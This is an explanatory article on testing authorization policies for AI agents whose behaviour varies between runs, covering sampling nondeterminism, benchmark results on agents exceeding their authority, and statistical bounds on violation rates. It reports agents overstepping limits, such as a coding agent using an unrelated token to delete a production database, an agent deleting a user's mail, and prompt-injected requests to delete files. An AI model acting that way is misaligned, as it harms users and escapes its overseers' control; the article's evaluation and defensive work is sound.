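# Testing authorization policies when the agent using them behaves randomly

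## What does it mean to test an authorization policy when the agent behaves randomly?

Authorization is the part of computer security that determines who may do what. An identity, such as an employee's account or a program, requests an action on a resource, like reading a file or deleting a customer record. Software compares the request with a set of rules, the authorization policy, and allows or refuses it. An AI agent is a system in which a language model picks the requests. It receives a task in ordinary language, then repeatedly calls tools, such as a mail client or a payment service, and reads the results. Companies and private users now give such agents permission to send email, move money and change files. The same agent can make different requests when given the same task twice, and the usual way of testing an authorization policy doesn't account for this.

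### Access control and its usual tests

The textbook model of access control is the access matrix, a table with a row for each identity and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the actions that the identity may perform on the resource, and a single row is called a capability list. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models respect such limits, reduces the classical check to two inputs, the current session's capability list and a label for the trustworthiness of the content that prompted the request. The request passes if the list covers it and the content is labeled trustworthy. The code that runs this check, outside the language model, is called the enforcement point.

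Testing an enforcement point is like testing any other function. The tester lists requests with their correct decisions, submits the requests and compares the results with the list. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) tested Open Policy Agent, a program that evaluates policies, on four requests it should allow and 17 it should deny. It returned the correct decision for all 21. Such a program always returns the same decision for the same request, so one try per case is enough.

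None of this tests how the requester behaves. If the requester is ordinary software, its developers wrote it for a known purpose, and other people can read the code. If the requester is an employee, the employer relies on training, supervision and the threat of dismissal. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, gives Android as an example of the software case. An app does a fixed set of jobs, its developer chooses permissions to suit them, and the phone's owner sees those permissions when installing the app.

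An agent has no fixed set of jobs from which to derive the list. The user's instruction defines the task, which can change halfway through, and the appropriate permissions change with it. An agent also can't be held accountable for a bad decision as a person can, so its behavior needs testing too. That behavior varies for two separate reasons.

### Random sampling and sensitivity to context

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score zᵢ for every candidate token i, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

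pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. T is the temperature, which the operator sets. With two candidates scored 2 and 1, the software draws the higher-scoring one 73% of the time when T is 1 and 88% when T is 0.5. As T approaches zero, that percentage approaches 100%.

In an agent, that token may be the start of a tool's name or of a recipient's address, and everything the agent does afterwards depends on it. Small chances also add up over a long task. If each of thirty steps had an independent 1% chance of leaving the usual path, about 26% of executions would leave it at least once.

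Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, but the output can still vary. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the result as deterministic "at least theoretically". *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared the output of models at temperature zero across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests that the hardware handles together), and found differences. Computers round the intermediate results of a calculation, and the rounding depends on how the hardware divides up the work. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the texts diverge from that point. Calculating in the more precise 32-bit number format almost eliminated the variation, but a customer who rents a model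 over the internet usually cannot choose the number format or the batch in which a request is processed.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes the randomness that designers add deliberately, which an operator can switch off, from the randomness of the implementation, which remains. The second kind has the most effect on a model when its options are close to equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities near 0 or 1 shift negligibly between hardware set-ups, but those between 0.2 and 0.8 shift significantly. The study looked at tokens, not agents' decisions, but it suggests that an agent's borderline choices, which matter most to a tester, are the least repeatable.

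Even if engineers removed all of this noise, the model's output would still depend on its whole context: the wording of the task, the standing instructions, the earlier messages, and every email or web page the agent has read. Some of that material comes from the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, ran into this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), the agent did well on a small "toy" inbox before she tried it on her real one. It then began deleting her real mail, although she had told it to confirm before acting, as ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* reports. Yue believes that the size of the real inbox caused the harness to summarise the earlier conversation, and that the summary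 left out her instruction. This explanation is her conjecture, but it is plausible and does not involve sampling.

Attackers can exploit the same sensitivity by planting instructions in a document the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, a model that runs deterministically can still produce prohibited actions when an attacker changes its input. At best, setting the temperature to zero makes the response to one exact input repeatable. It could even hide a problem. An agent that takes prohibited actions in 5% of attempts on every wording of a task might, at temperature zero, take them every time on a few wordings and never on the rest. A tester who tried only one of the harmless wordings would see no violations.

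Variation from sampling and variation from context therefore require different kinds of repetition. A scenario is one test situation, made up of a task, an environment and the content that the agent will meet. A run is one execution of the agent on one scenario. Repeated runs of a single scenario show the effect of sampling, but showing the effect of context takes more scenarios, because even a thousand runs on one inbox are poor evidence about how the agent will behave with a different one.

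### What the user meant and what the policy grants

In access control, the "principal" is the identity that makes a request, which would be the agent, but in agency law it is the party on whose behalf someone else acts, which would be the person giving the agent its task. The literature on AI agents uses both meanings. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark built from real cases of overstepping, uses the legal one and tests whether an agent keeps to the scope "assigned by its principal". It is clearer to avoid the word and refer to the agent, which exercises the permissions, and the user, the person or organisation that delegates authority to it.

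Four further terms describe what can go wrong between them:

- **Intended authority** is what the user meant the agent to be allowed to do for the task at hand.
- **Granted permission** is what the policy, as written, lets the agent do.
- An **out-of-scope request** is an action that the agent attempts outside its intended authority, whether or not the action takes effect.
- An **executed violation** is an out-of-scope request that does take effect.

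Hagverdiyev uses a small example to distinguish the four. A user asks an assistant to summarise a file called report.txt. Text that the assistant retrieves during the task contains an instruction to delete the file, and the model requests the deletion. The user intended only for the file to be read, so the request is out of scope as soon as the agent makes it. Whether the file is deleted depends on the permissions that the service has on record.

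| Granted permission | Agent's request | Within intended authority? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and delete report.txt | Delete it | No | Executed violation |
| Read report.txt | Delete it | No | Out-of-scope request, blocked |
| Read report.txt | Read it | Yes | The task goes ahead |
| Read a different folder only | Read report.txt | Yes | Legitimate work, blocked |

In Hagverdiyev's notation, a request q consists of an action, a resource and arguments, and Iₜ is the set of requests that the user's task t authorizes. The variable C equals 1 when q is outside Iₜ, and H equals 1 when C = 1 and the service carries out the request. Changing the policy can change H for a given request without changing C.

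His experiment separated the two by recording each request once and submitting the identical request under several policies. Five small models, working through scenarios with planted instructions, made 2,054 out-of-scope requests. Under broad permissions 1,649 of them took effect, and under permissions limited to the task none did. The other 405 failed even under broad permissions, so their failure can't be attributed to the narrower policies. The researcher also wrote the narrow permissions by hand for each task, so the result doesn't show whether anyone could write such permissions for the changing tasks of a real office.

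### An assistant with three rules

Consider an assistant that reads its user's mail, sends mail and pays the invoices that arrive. The example extends one from Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, and its policy has three rules:

- The personal-data rule: the assistant may not send personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- The payment cap: total payments to any one recipient may not exceed a fixed amount per day.
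- The revocation rule: once the user revokes access, the assistant may send nothing further.

The rules differ in how exactly a program can check them. For the payment cap, the enforcement point keeps a running total for each recipient and each day, takes the date from a clock that the assistant cannot alter, and allows a new payment only if the total plus that payment stays within the cap. If the cap is €1,000 and a supplier has already received €700 that day, the enforcement point would refuse a €400 payment, even though either amount alone is under the cap. To check the revocation rule, it needs only a record of whether the user has withdrawn access.

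The personal-data rule is harder to check. Looking up the recipient on the approved list gives an exact answer, but a person or program has to judge whether a message contains personal data. A string of digits, for example, may be an order number or a patient's file number. Ray gives this task to a fallible judge, such as a trained classifier, which will miss some violations and block some harmless messages. A runtime monitor is a component that watches a run and blocks actions based on such judgments.

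Both sources of variation affect the assistant. It may pay an unusual invoice in one run and ask the user about the same invoice in another. Its context also changes whenever a supplier writes to it.

### The deletion of the PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Both PocketOS and its hosting provider, Railway, published accounts, so what happened is unusually clear. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, it was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It then searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to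 its task, and used it to send Railway a delete command.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in a passage quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* that his company had created the token only to add and remove custom web domains. He had not known that it also gave authority over everything else, including deletion. Railway's version, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is largely the same. The token had account-wide scope, the broadest that Railway issues. Narrower scopes existed, but the screen for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Railway's interface authenticated the request and carried it out, as it would have done for a deployment script.

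Railway later recovered the data. It also changed the interface so that deletions wait 48 hours and the customer can undo them, a safeguard its dashboard already had. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that the agent, when asked for an explanation, wrote to Crane that "you never asked me to delete anything". A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but Railway agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

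The intended authority covered only a repair in staging, but the granted permission covered the whole account. The agent's request to delete was an out-of-scope request, and it became an executed violation when the deletion ran seconds later. No attacker was involved, and no check malfunctioned. Other agents have overstepped in different ways, and *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against a user's intention.

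### Three questions to test separately

A tester can measure how the agent tends to behave as a frequency, such as the violation rate, which is the probability that a run contains an executed violation, for a stated distribution of scenarios. For the invoice assistant, a tester would build many inboxes, run the assistant on each several times and count the runs that contain an executed violation. The result applies only to one model in one harness, and it can change when either does. Good conduct is worth measuring even where other safeguards exist. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents in business settings, treats an agent's own judgment of its authority as one layer of defence alongside technical enforcement, not as a substitute for it.

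Whether the system enforces the policy depends on the code around the model. If every payment has to pass through the enforcement point, a condition called complete mediation, an engineer can check that the payment cap is enforced without knowing how often the assistant tries to overpay. The tests can be conventional ones, with fixed requests and known answers. Railway's interface would have passed such a test, because the token carried account-wide permission and the policy as written allowed the delete command.

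The remaining question is whether the permissions the policy grants match the authority users intended to give. Suppose a swindler sends the invoice assistant a forged bill for €400. Paying it breaks none of the three rules, but no user meant to allow it. Or suppose a programmer applies the revocation rule to outgoing mail but forgets payments, so money continues to leave the account after the user has withdrawn access. Perfect enforcement of the policy would not help in either case. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues strongly for enforcement outside the model, but it acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what users intended, and it lists verifying that match as an open research problem.

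## How often do agents exceed the authority they were given when nothing blocks them?

An agent's tendency to exceed its authority is easiest to measure without enforcement, because every out-of-scope request then takes effect and a tester can count it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* presents AuthorizationBench, a benchmark that measures it this way. In results from October 2026, agents committed a violation in 19.2% of runs, although a careful agent could have completed the tasks without one.

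### How AuthorizationBench defines a violation

Each task has an "authorization contract" (I, C, O). I is the user's instruction in ordinary language. C is a list of completion criteria, any one of which is enough to finish the task. O is a list of actions the agent is not authorized to take. A run contains a violation if the agent takes any action in O, whether or not it finishes the task or does any damage.

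In one task, a user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult an online forum. The agent posts the user's sensitive code in a forum reply and then reports the correct fix. Reporting the fix meets a criterion in C, but posting the code is an action in O because the user never authorized the agent to post from their account.

The researchers wrote the first contracts from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping, found in news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They then changed the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent in these tasks to create 242 more, for a total of 286. Every task contains some pressure to overstep, such as a vague instruction, a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or a colleague without authority who calls the forbidden action urgent. In 118 tasks the pressure is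 malicious, with planted text that either commands the forbidden action or forges permission for it.

The agents work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with simulated services. The sandbox doesn't block the forbidden action, because being able to delete a file isn't the same as having permission to delete it. The agent can also continue after finishing the task, and any overstepping after that point counts. A language model plays the user and replies only when the agent contacts it. This simulated user approves proposals that fit the task and refuses those that don't, but never volunteers where the limits are. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reads the record of each run and decides whether the agent committed a violation. A human labeled 100 runs without seeing Claude's verdicts and agreed with 97 of them.

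### Rates across models and settings

The researchers tested four models in three harnesses, each at low and high reasoning effort, which controls how much the model deliberates before acting. Each of the 24 configurations ran all 286 tasks once, for a total of 6,864 runs, of which 1,315 contained a violation. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation, first at low effort and then at high.

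| Model | OpenHands | OpenAI Agents SDK | Claude Agent SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.7 / 13.3 | 16.4 / 10.5 | 19.9 / 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.7 / 18.9 | 16.1 / 21.7 | 16.8 / 18.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.9 / 16.8 | 19.6 / 21.3 | 19.6 / 20.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 22.0 / 23.8 | 25.5 / 26.6 | 24.8 / 19.2 |

More deliberation made no difference overall, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But with more effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%, both statistically significant changes.

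Agents committed violations about as often when they finished the task (19.1% of runs) as when they didn't (19.7%). In one unfinished run, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to find a sales target in its workspace. It searched the home directory outside that workspace, read a private finance file, and then ran out of steps.

In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action caused direct harm, such as a financial loss or a privacy breach, the violation rate was 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the comparison doesn't establish that agents hold back when an action would do damage. Tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all violations, so an evaluation that counted only harmful violations would have missed more than a third of them.

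On 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of the pressure, agents exceeded their authority more often under benign pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious injection (17.6%). This was true for all four models. These figures may understate the danger from attackers, because the injected texts were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep revising a text until it works.

### Does consulting the user help?

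Agents could ask the simulated user a question at any time, and in 31.8% of runs they did so before finishing the task. Violations occurred in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area, the odds of a violation were still about 40% lower in runs where the agent asked a question.

This is an association, since nobody assigned some agents to ask and others not to. Agents may ask more readily on tasks where the limit is easy to notice, and they might have stayed within it on those tasks anyway. Also, in 214 of the 313 runs that contained both a violation and a question at any point, the agent asked only after the first violation, too late to prevent it.

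Counting those 214 runs in the group that didn't ask widens the contrast to about 5% against 25%, but it biases the comparison in favor of asking, because a run in which the agent oversteps at its first step can never count as one in which it asked first. An experiment that required some agents to ask and prevented others from asking would give a better answer. It would also need real users, who may be unavailable, change their minds or approve requests out of fatigue.

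### Violations recur in the same scenarios

It takes repeated runs to show whether violations occur at random or recur on the same tasks, so the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in each of the 24 configurations. This gave 720 agent-task pairs and 2,160 runs. In 75.7% of runs, the agent finished the task without a violation, which counted as a safe completion. If runs were independent and had the same chance of success each time, about 43% of pairs (0.757³) would have three safe completions. In fact, 458 of the 720 pairs (63.6%) did.

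Counting violations alone gives a similar picture. If every run carried an independent 19.2% risk, the probability of at least one violation in three runs would be

1 − (1 − 0.192)³ ≈ 0.47

At least one violation occurred in 175 pairs, or 24.3%. The 19.2% rate comes from the full benchmark, and the rate on these 30 tasks may differ somewhat, but it would have to be as low as 9% for independent runs to produce the observed figure. Differences between agents can't explain the gap either, because even at 10.5%, the lowest rate of any configuration, independent runs would produce at least one violation in 28% of pairs.

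So the violations are concentrated in a minority of pairs. For example, agents would produce both figures if they overstepped in about 78% of runs on a quarter of the pairs and never on the others, though the real distribution is surely less clear-cut.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, found the same unevenness within individual models. They built 648 tasks with no attacker, each with a permitted route and a tempting unauthorized shortcut. For instance, an agent drafting a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for extra material. They ran each of 13 models four times on every task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57.1% of runs. If every run had the same independent risk, it would have overstepped at least once on 97% of tasks. It did so on only 66.2%, and on those tasks it overstepped in about 86% of runs.

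| Agents tested | Violations per run | Runs per task | At least one violation, if runs were independent | At least one violation, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuthorizationBench, all configurations | 19.2% | 3 | 47% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Cao and colleagues) | 57.1% | 4 | 97% | 66.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (Cao and colleagues) | 38.9% | 4 | 86% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Cao and colleagues) | 16.8% | 4 | 52% | 25.1% |

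Chance still matters, and how much depends on how many tasks are borderline for a given agent. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, one model attempted 32 test situations five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on 16. These results measure task success rather than authorization, but they show that borderline cases can be common.

Because of this clustering, a user with a risky task can expect trouble on most attempts, and starting again is unlikely to help. It also strengthens the case for testing new scenarios over repeating old ones. Clustering also affects significance tests. When AuthorizationBench treated all 2,184 matched runs in its harm comparison as independent, the difference appeared highly significant (p = 0.002), but it did not when the paper counted each pair of tasks once (p = 0.12).

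### The same model in a different harness

In the first table, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in OpenHands and in the OpenAI harness, averaged over the two effort levels, but in 18.9% in the Claude harness. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference between harnesses. The study gave coding agents 500 harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. The paper attributes the gap to how the products handle permission, since OpenHands tends to stop and ask before continuing, while Claude Code, as run in the study, let the model proceed.

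Violation rates should be reported with completion rates, because a lower violation rate is no improvement if the agent merely does less. Doing less doesn't seem to explain the lower rate in OpenHands, where agents completed 74.8% of tasks, compared with 69.9% in Claude Code. It does explain much of the drop that Cao and colleagues found when they put the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B into a harness that plans all the steps before carrying them out. The model's violation rate fell from 61% to 8%, but among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share in which it completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

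### Do agents misapply rules or misjudge unstated limits?

An agent may overstep because it can't apply a rule or because nobody has told it the rule. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested the first possibility on three models, using 96 invented cases in which a written policy determined the right answer. One policy, for example, lets the agent move a meeting that only employees attend, but not one in a protected calendar slot. The agent had all the facts it needed and could either act or ask for approval. The tools did not block unauthorized calls.

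Each model received the cases in three forms, which removed possible sources of error one by one. The first gave the policy in ordinary prose. The second gave it as a structured logical rule, so the model only had to check the facts against the rule. The third added the correct decision, so the model only had to carry it out. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on cases where it should act and on cases where it should ask.

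| Form of the policy | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 97.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Structured rule | 98.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Correct decision supplied | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

None of the models attempted an unauthorized action in any of the three forms. With the prose policy, all six wrong decisions were unnecessary questions. The models made no errors at 17 decision points adapted from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, where the policy requires the customer's confirmation before an order is changed. In a separate study with five model families, agents acted without the approval required by a standing policy in only 2 of 600 cases. These near-perfect scores leave almost no room for improvement from restating the policy. They also make it unlikely that the violations in AuthorizationBench happen because models can't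 follow a short, clear rule.

The tasks in AuthorizationBench deliberately leave the limit on the agent's authority unstated. Qu and colleagues tested the effect of this by running 76 scenarios with and without an explicit statement of what the user had agreed to. Removing the statement raised the violation rate from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In their larger benchmark, where other features of the scenarios also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Stating the limits seems to reduce violations, but it is uncertain by how much.

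Agents don't always decide correctly even when they have the list of permissions and the labels on content, the two inputs to the classical check. *SudoBench* gave both to ten models and tested them on pairs of scenarios, where the agent should carry out a request in one version and refuse it in the other. The models got both versions right in only 49% of pairs, and failed to carry out 37% of the requests they should have accepted. The scenarios include instructions embedded in documents, which makes them harder than applying one clear rule.

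When the limits of a model's authority are unclear, asking what it would do is a poor substitute for observing what it does. In the main part of his study, Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action and asked them to choose between acting, asking permission, requesting a missing fact and refusing. He then gave them the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model asked the user less often in the second test. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of cases in the first test and 4.2% in the second. The tests differ in several ways, including whether the model sees the proposed action, so the cause of the drop is unknown.

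People disagree about unstated limits too. Three human annotators labeled Pochampally's scenarios, including 12 in which the proposed action went beyond the user's request. In eight of those, the majority still thought the agent should go ahead. A violation rate therefore depends partly on whose reading of the instruction the benchmark uses.

### Why these rates are not deployment frequencies

The 19.2% rate comes from tasks that the researchers chose for provoking overstepping. Each task derives from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and applies some pressure. Cao and colleagues selected for violations even more directly, accepting a task automatically only if at least two of eight trial runs produced one. They describe their benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often violations occur in ordinary use. *SNARE* (2026), which generates coding tasks designed to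 elicit overstepping, reports a rate of 19.51% over 10,000 runs. The two rates are probably close by coincidence, since a different choice of tasks would have changed either one.

Most everyday tasks probably offer less temptation, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower. But other features of AuthorizationBench may make its figure too low. It counts only the actions listed in each contract, so it misses unforeseen violations. Its runs last about five minutes and at most 35 turns, while an agent that works for days has many more opportunities to overstep.

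The judge is a smaller source of error, although its mistakes tend to be in borderline cases. In one disputed run, the user asked the agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the agent also sent the venues, cities, ticket tiers and a short memo. The human annotator considered this a violation, but the judge didn't.

A company needs a rate measured on scenarios like those its own agent will face, because adjusting the published figure can't correct for all this.

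## What can repeated runs prove about the rate of violations?

Suppose a company runs its invoice assistant once on each of 300 scenarios like those it will face in use, and finds no violation. The true violation rate may still be above zero, because a rare violation can easily not occur in 300 runs. The binomial distribution gives an upper limit on the rate.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

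Let v be the violation rate and n the number of runs. If the runs are independent, the probability that exactly k of them contain a violation is

P(k) = C(n, k) vᵏ (1 − v)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. After observing x violations, the tester looks for the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with so few. The one-sided 95% upper limit, u, is the value of v at which x or fewer violations would have a probability of exactly 5%:

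P(0) + P(1) + … + P(x) = 0.05

Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is exact in the sense that it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of the normal approximation, which fails for rates near zero. If the tester saw no violations, only P(0) remains on the left:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation 3/n is called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The last column of the table assumes that an agent runs 10,000 times a day and violates the policy exactly as often as the limit allows.

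| Runs without a violation | 95% upper limit on the rate | Violations at 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 a day |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 a day |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 every 100 days |

At a violation rate of 0.1%, this agent would commit about 3,650 violations a year. A company that could tolerate one a year would need a rate below one in 3.65 million, and demonstrating that would take about 11 million runs without a violation.

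*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark that counts how often agents do damage, uses the rule to set its sample size. It plans a few hundred runs for each condition to support a claim that damage occurs in under 1% of runs.

The number of clean runs needed also depends on the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies in simulation, uses 90% confidence and needs about 45 clean runs to bound a failure rate at 5%, where 95% confidence would take 59. A two-sided 95% interval divides the 5% chance of error between its two ends, so its upper limit after 300 clean runs is 1.2%. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply a two-sided interval to a model's answers in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*.

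The tester can still bound the violation rate at 1% after seeing one violation in 473 runs or two in 628, but has to choose the number of runs beforehand. Extending the test each time a violation appears invalidates the calculation, and checking continuously requires a different kind of interval.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. That probability would also depend on what the tester believed before the test. A clean record also doesn't rule out violation rates below the limit. An agent with a rate of 0.1% would complete 300 runs without a violation 74% of the time.

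### What the bound assumes

The calculation requires independent runs, scenarios drawn from the deployment distribution, a system that doesn't change, and a judge that labels every run correctly.

The choice of scenarios can matter more than the number of runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes the extreme case where all the harm occurs in situations that are very rare in the test but very common in deployment, so a clean test places no limit on harm in deployment. In a milder case, 95% of the invoice assistant's real work resembles the test and 5% is a kind of email the testers never thought of. Three thousand clean runs bound the violation rate at 0.1% for the familiar work, but the rate for the unfamiliar emails could be as high as 100%, so the overall rate could be as high as 5.1%.

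Kaur also compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts scored about 0.18 for textual similarity to each other and about 0.06 for similarity to the real queries, so the sets don't resemble ordinary use. They may still resemble what attackers write, but checking that would require a large public collection of real attacks.

After a change to the system, the tester has to start counting runs again. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to one fixed prompt and saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0. Some changes happen without the tester's knowledge. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing new versions of agents, warns that a provider may update the model during a test. A provider may also store the answer to a repeated input and return it again, so runs that look separate are copies of one.

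Runs may also affect each other if the agent has a memory. If the invoice assistant finds a password on Monday and keeps it, Tuesday's run starts from a more dangerous position than any fresh test run did. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated how large this effect can be for a harmful task with four steps. An evaluator tests each step ten times from a prepared starting point, and the agent fails every time. The evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. These results justify that confidence for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

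Even those figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment than it was from the prepared starting points. This must hold whatever has happened before, not just on average. Suppose each of two steps succeeds 1% of the time. If successes are independent, the agent completes both steps one time in 10,000. But if some hidden condition, such as a misconfigured server, makes both steps succeed or both fail, the agent completes both one time in 100. Testing each step separately cannot reveal the difference.

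### How judge errors limit the measurement

Let s be the share of violating runs that the judge flags, and f the share of clean runs that it flags by mistake. The expected share of flagged runs is

s·v + f·(1 − v)

Suppose s is 90% and f is 1%. In 3,000 runs, the judge would flag about 30 for an agent that never commits a violation and about 33 for one that commits a violation in 0.1% of runs. Chance alone typically moves the count by about five, so the tester cannot tell the two agents apart. More runs would reduce the effect of chance, but the tester would then need to know f very precisely to subtract the false flags. Even if the judge flagged none of 300 runs that had been labeled clean by hand, f could still be as high as 1%.

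Having people review every flagged run is a better solution, because 30 runs are quick to read. Review removes false flags, but it doesn't find the violations the judge missed. If the judge catches a share s of violations and reviewers confirm none in n runs, the upper bound on s·v is 3/n, so the bound on the violation rate v is 3/(n·s). With s at 80%, 3,000 runs bound the rate at 0.125% instead of 0.1%. This is a small loss if the judge misses violations at random. But if it never recognises a certain kind of violation, no number of runs can bound the rate of that kind.

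The judge in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* agreed with a human on 97 of 100 labels. Even if those 100 had been a simple random sample, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 7.6%. That much disagreement matters little for a violation rate of 19.2%, but it is 76 times as large as a violation rate of 0.1%.

Bhardwaj recommends judging by fixed rules where possible. For the invoice assistant's payment cap, a program can add up the payments in the bank's ledger and find every breach. The personal-data rule has no such ledger, so the smallest violation rate a tester can measure will be higher there.

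### Why repeated runs of one scenario count for less

Violations tend to recur in the same scenarios, so a second run of a scenario adds less information than a run of a new one. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same scenario. It equals the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios, which is 0 if the scenario makes no difference and 1 if all runs of a scenario end alike. If σ² is the variance of a single outcome, the average of m runs of one scenario has variance

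(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample people in groups. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would yield an equally precise estimate. With 30 scenarios, 100 runs of each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 59 independent ones.

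| Scenarios | Runs of each | Design effect at ρ = 0.5 | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 50.5 | 59 |
| 300 | 10 | 5.5 | 545 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 1,500 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 3,000 |

Running the same 30 scenarios more times would hardly help. As m grows, the equivalent number of independent runs approaches 60, which is the number of scenarios divided by ρ.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In AuthorizationBench's repeated runs, 458 of the 720 agent-task pairs had three safe completions, and the other 262 pairs had about 261 in total. The correlation ρ for safe completion was between about 0.34 and 0.67, depending on how those 261 were distributed. Lower values also occur. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, four models answered 120 prompts five times each, and the correlation was 0.258. The design effect of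 5.90 reduced 2,400 possible responses to the equivalent of 407 independent ones.

The right limit on the violation rate depends on how the risk is spread over scenarios. For 30 scenarios with 100 clean runs each, putting the equivalent number into the rule of three would give a limit of 3/59, or about 5%. Kaur advises against this because the design effect describes the variance of an average, and the exact bound needs a whole number of independent trials. If the agent violates about half the time in a few scenarios and never in the others, ρ is about 0.5 and the limit is about 5%. But if the risk varies smoothly between scenarios, following a beta distribution, the same ρ gives a limit of 1.9%.

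A tester cannot tell from a clean record which case applies, or estimate ρ, because every outcome is the same and estimating ρ requires variation. To avoid assuming anything about ρ, the tester can count each scenario as one trial. Thirty clean scenarios then give an upper bound of 9.5% on the violation rate, almost a hundred times the 0.1% bound that 3,000 independent runs would give.

Published results don't always make clear what was counted. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but reported how many prompts led to harm, not how many responses were harmful. The share of prompts that can produce harm is therefore between 0.33% and 3.09% at 95% confidence, but readers can't calculate the share of responses that are harmful, which is what users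 would experience.

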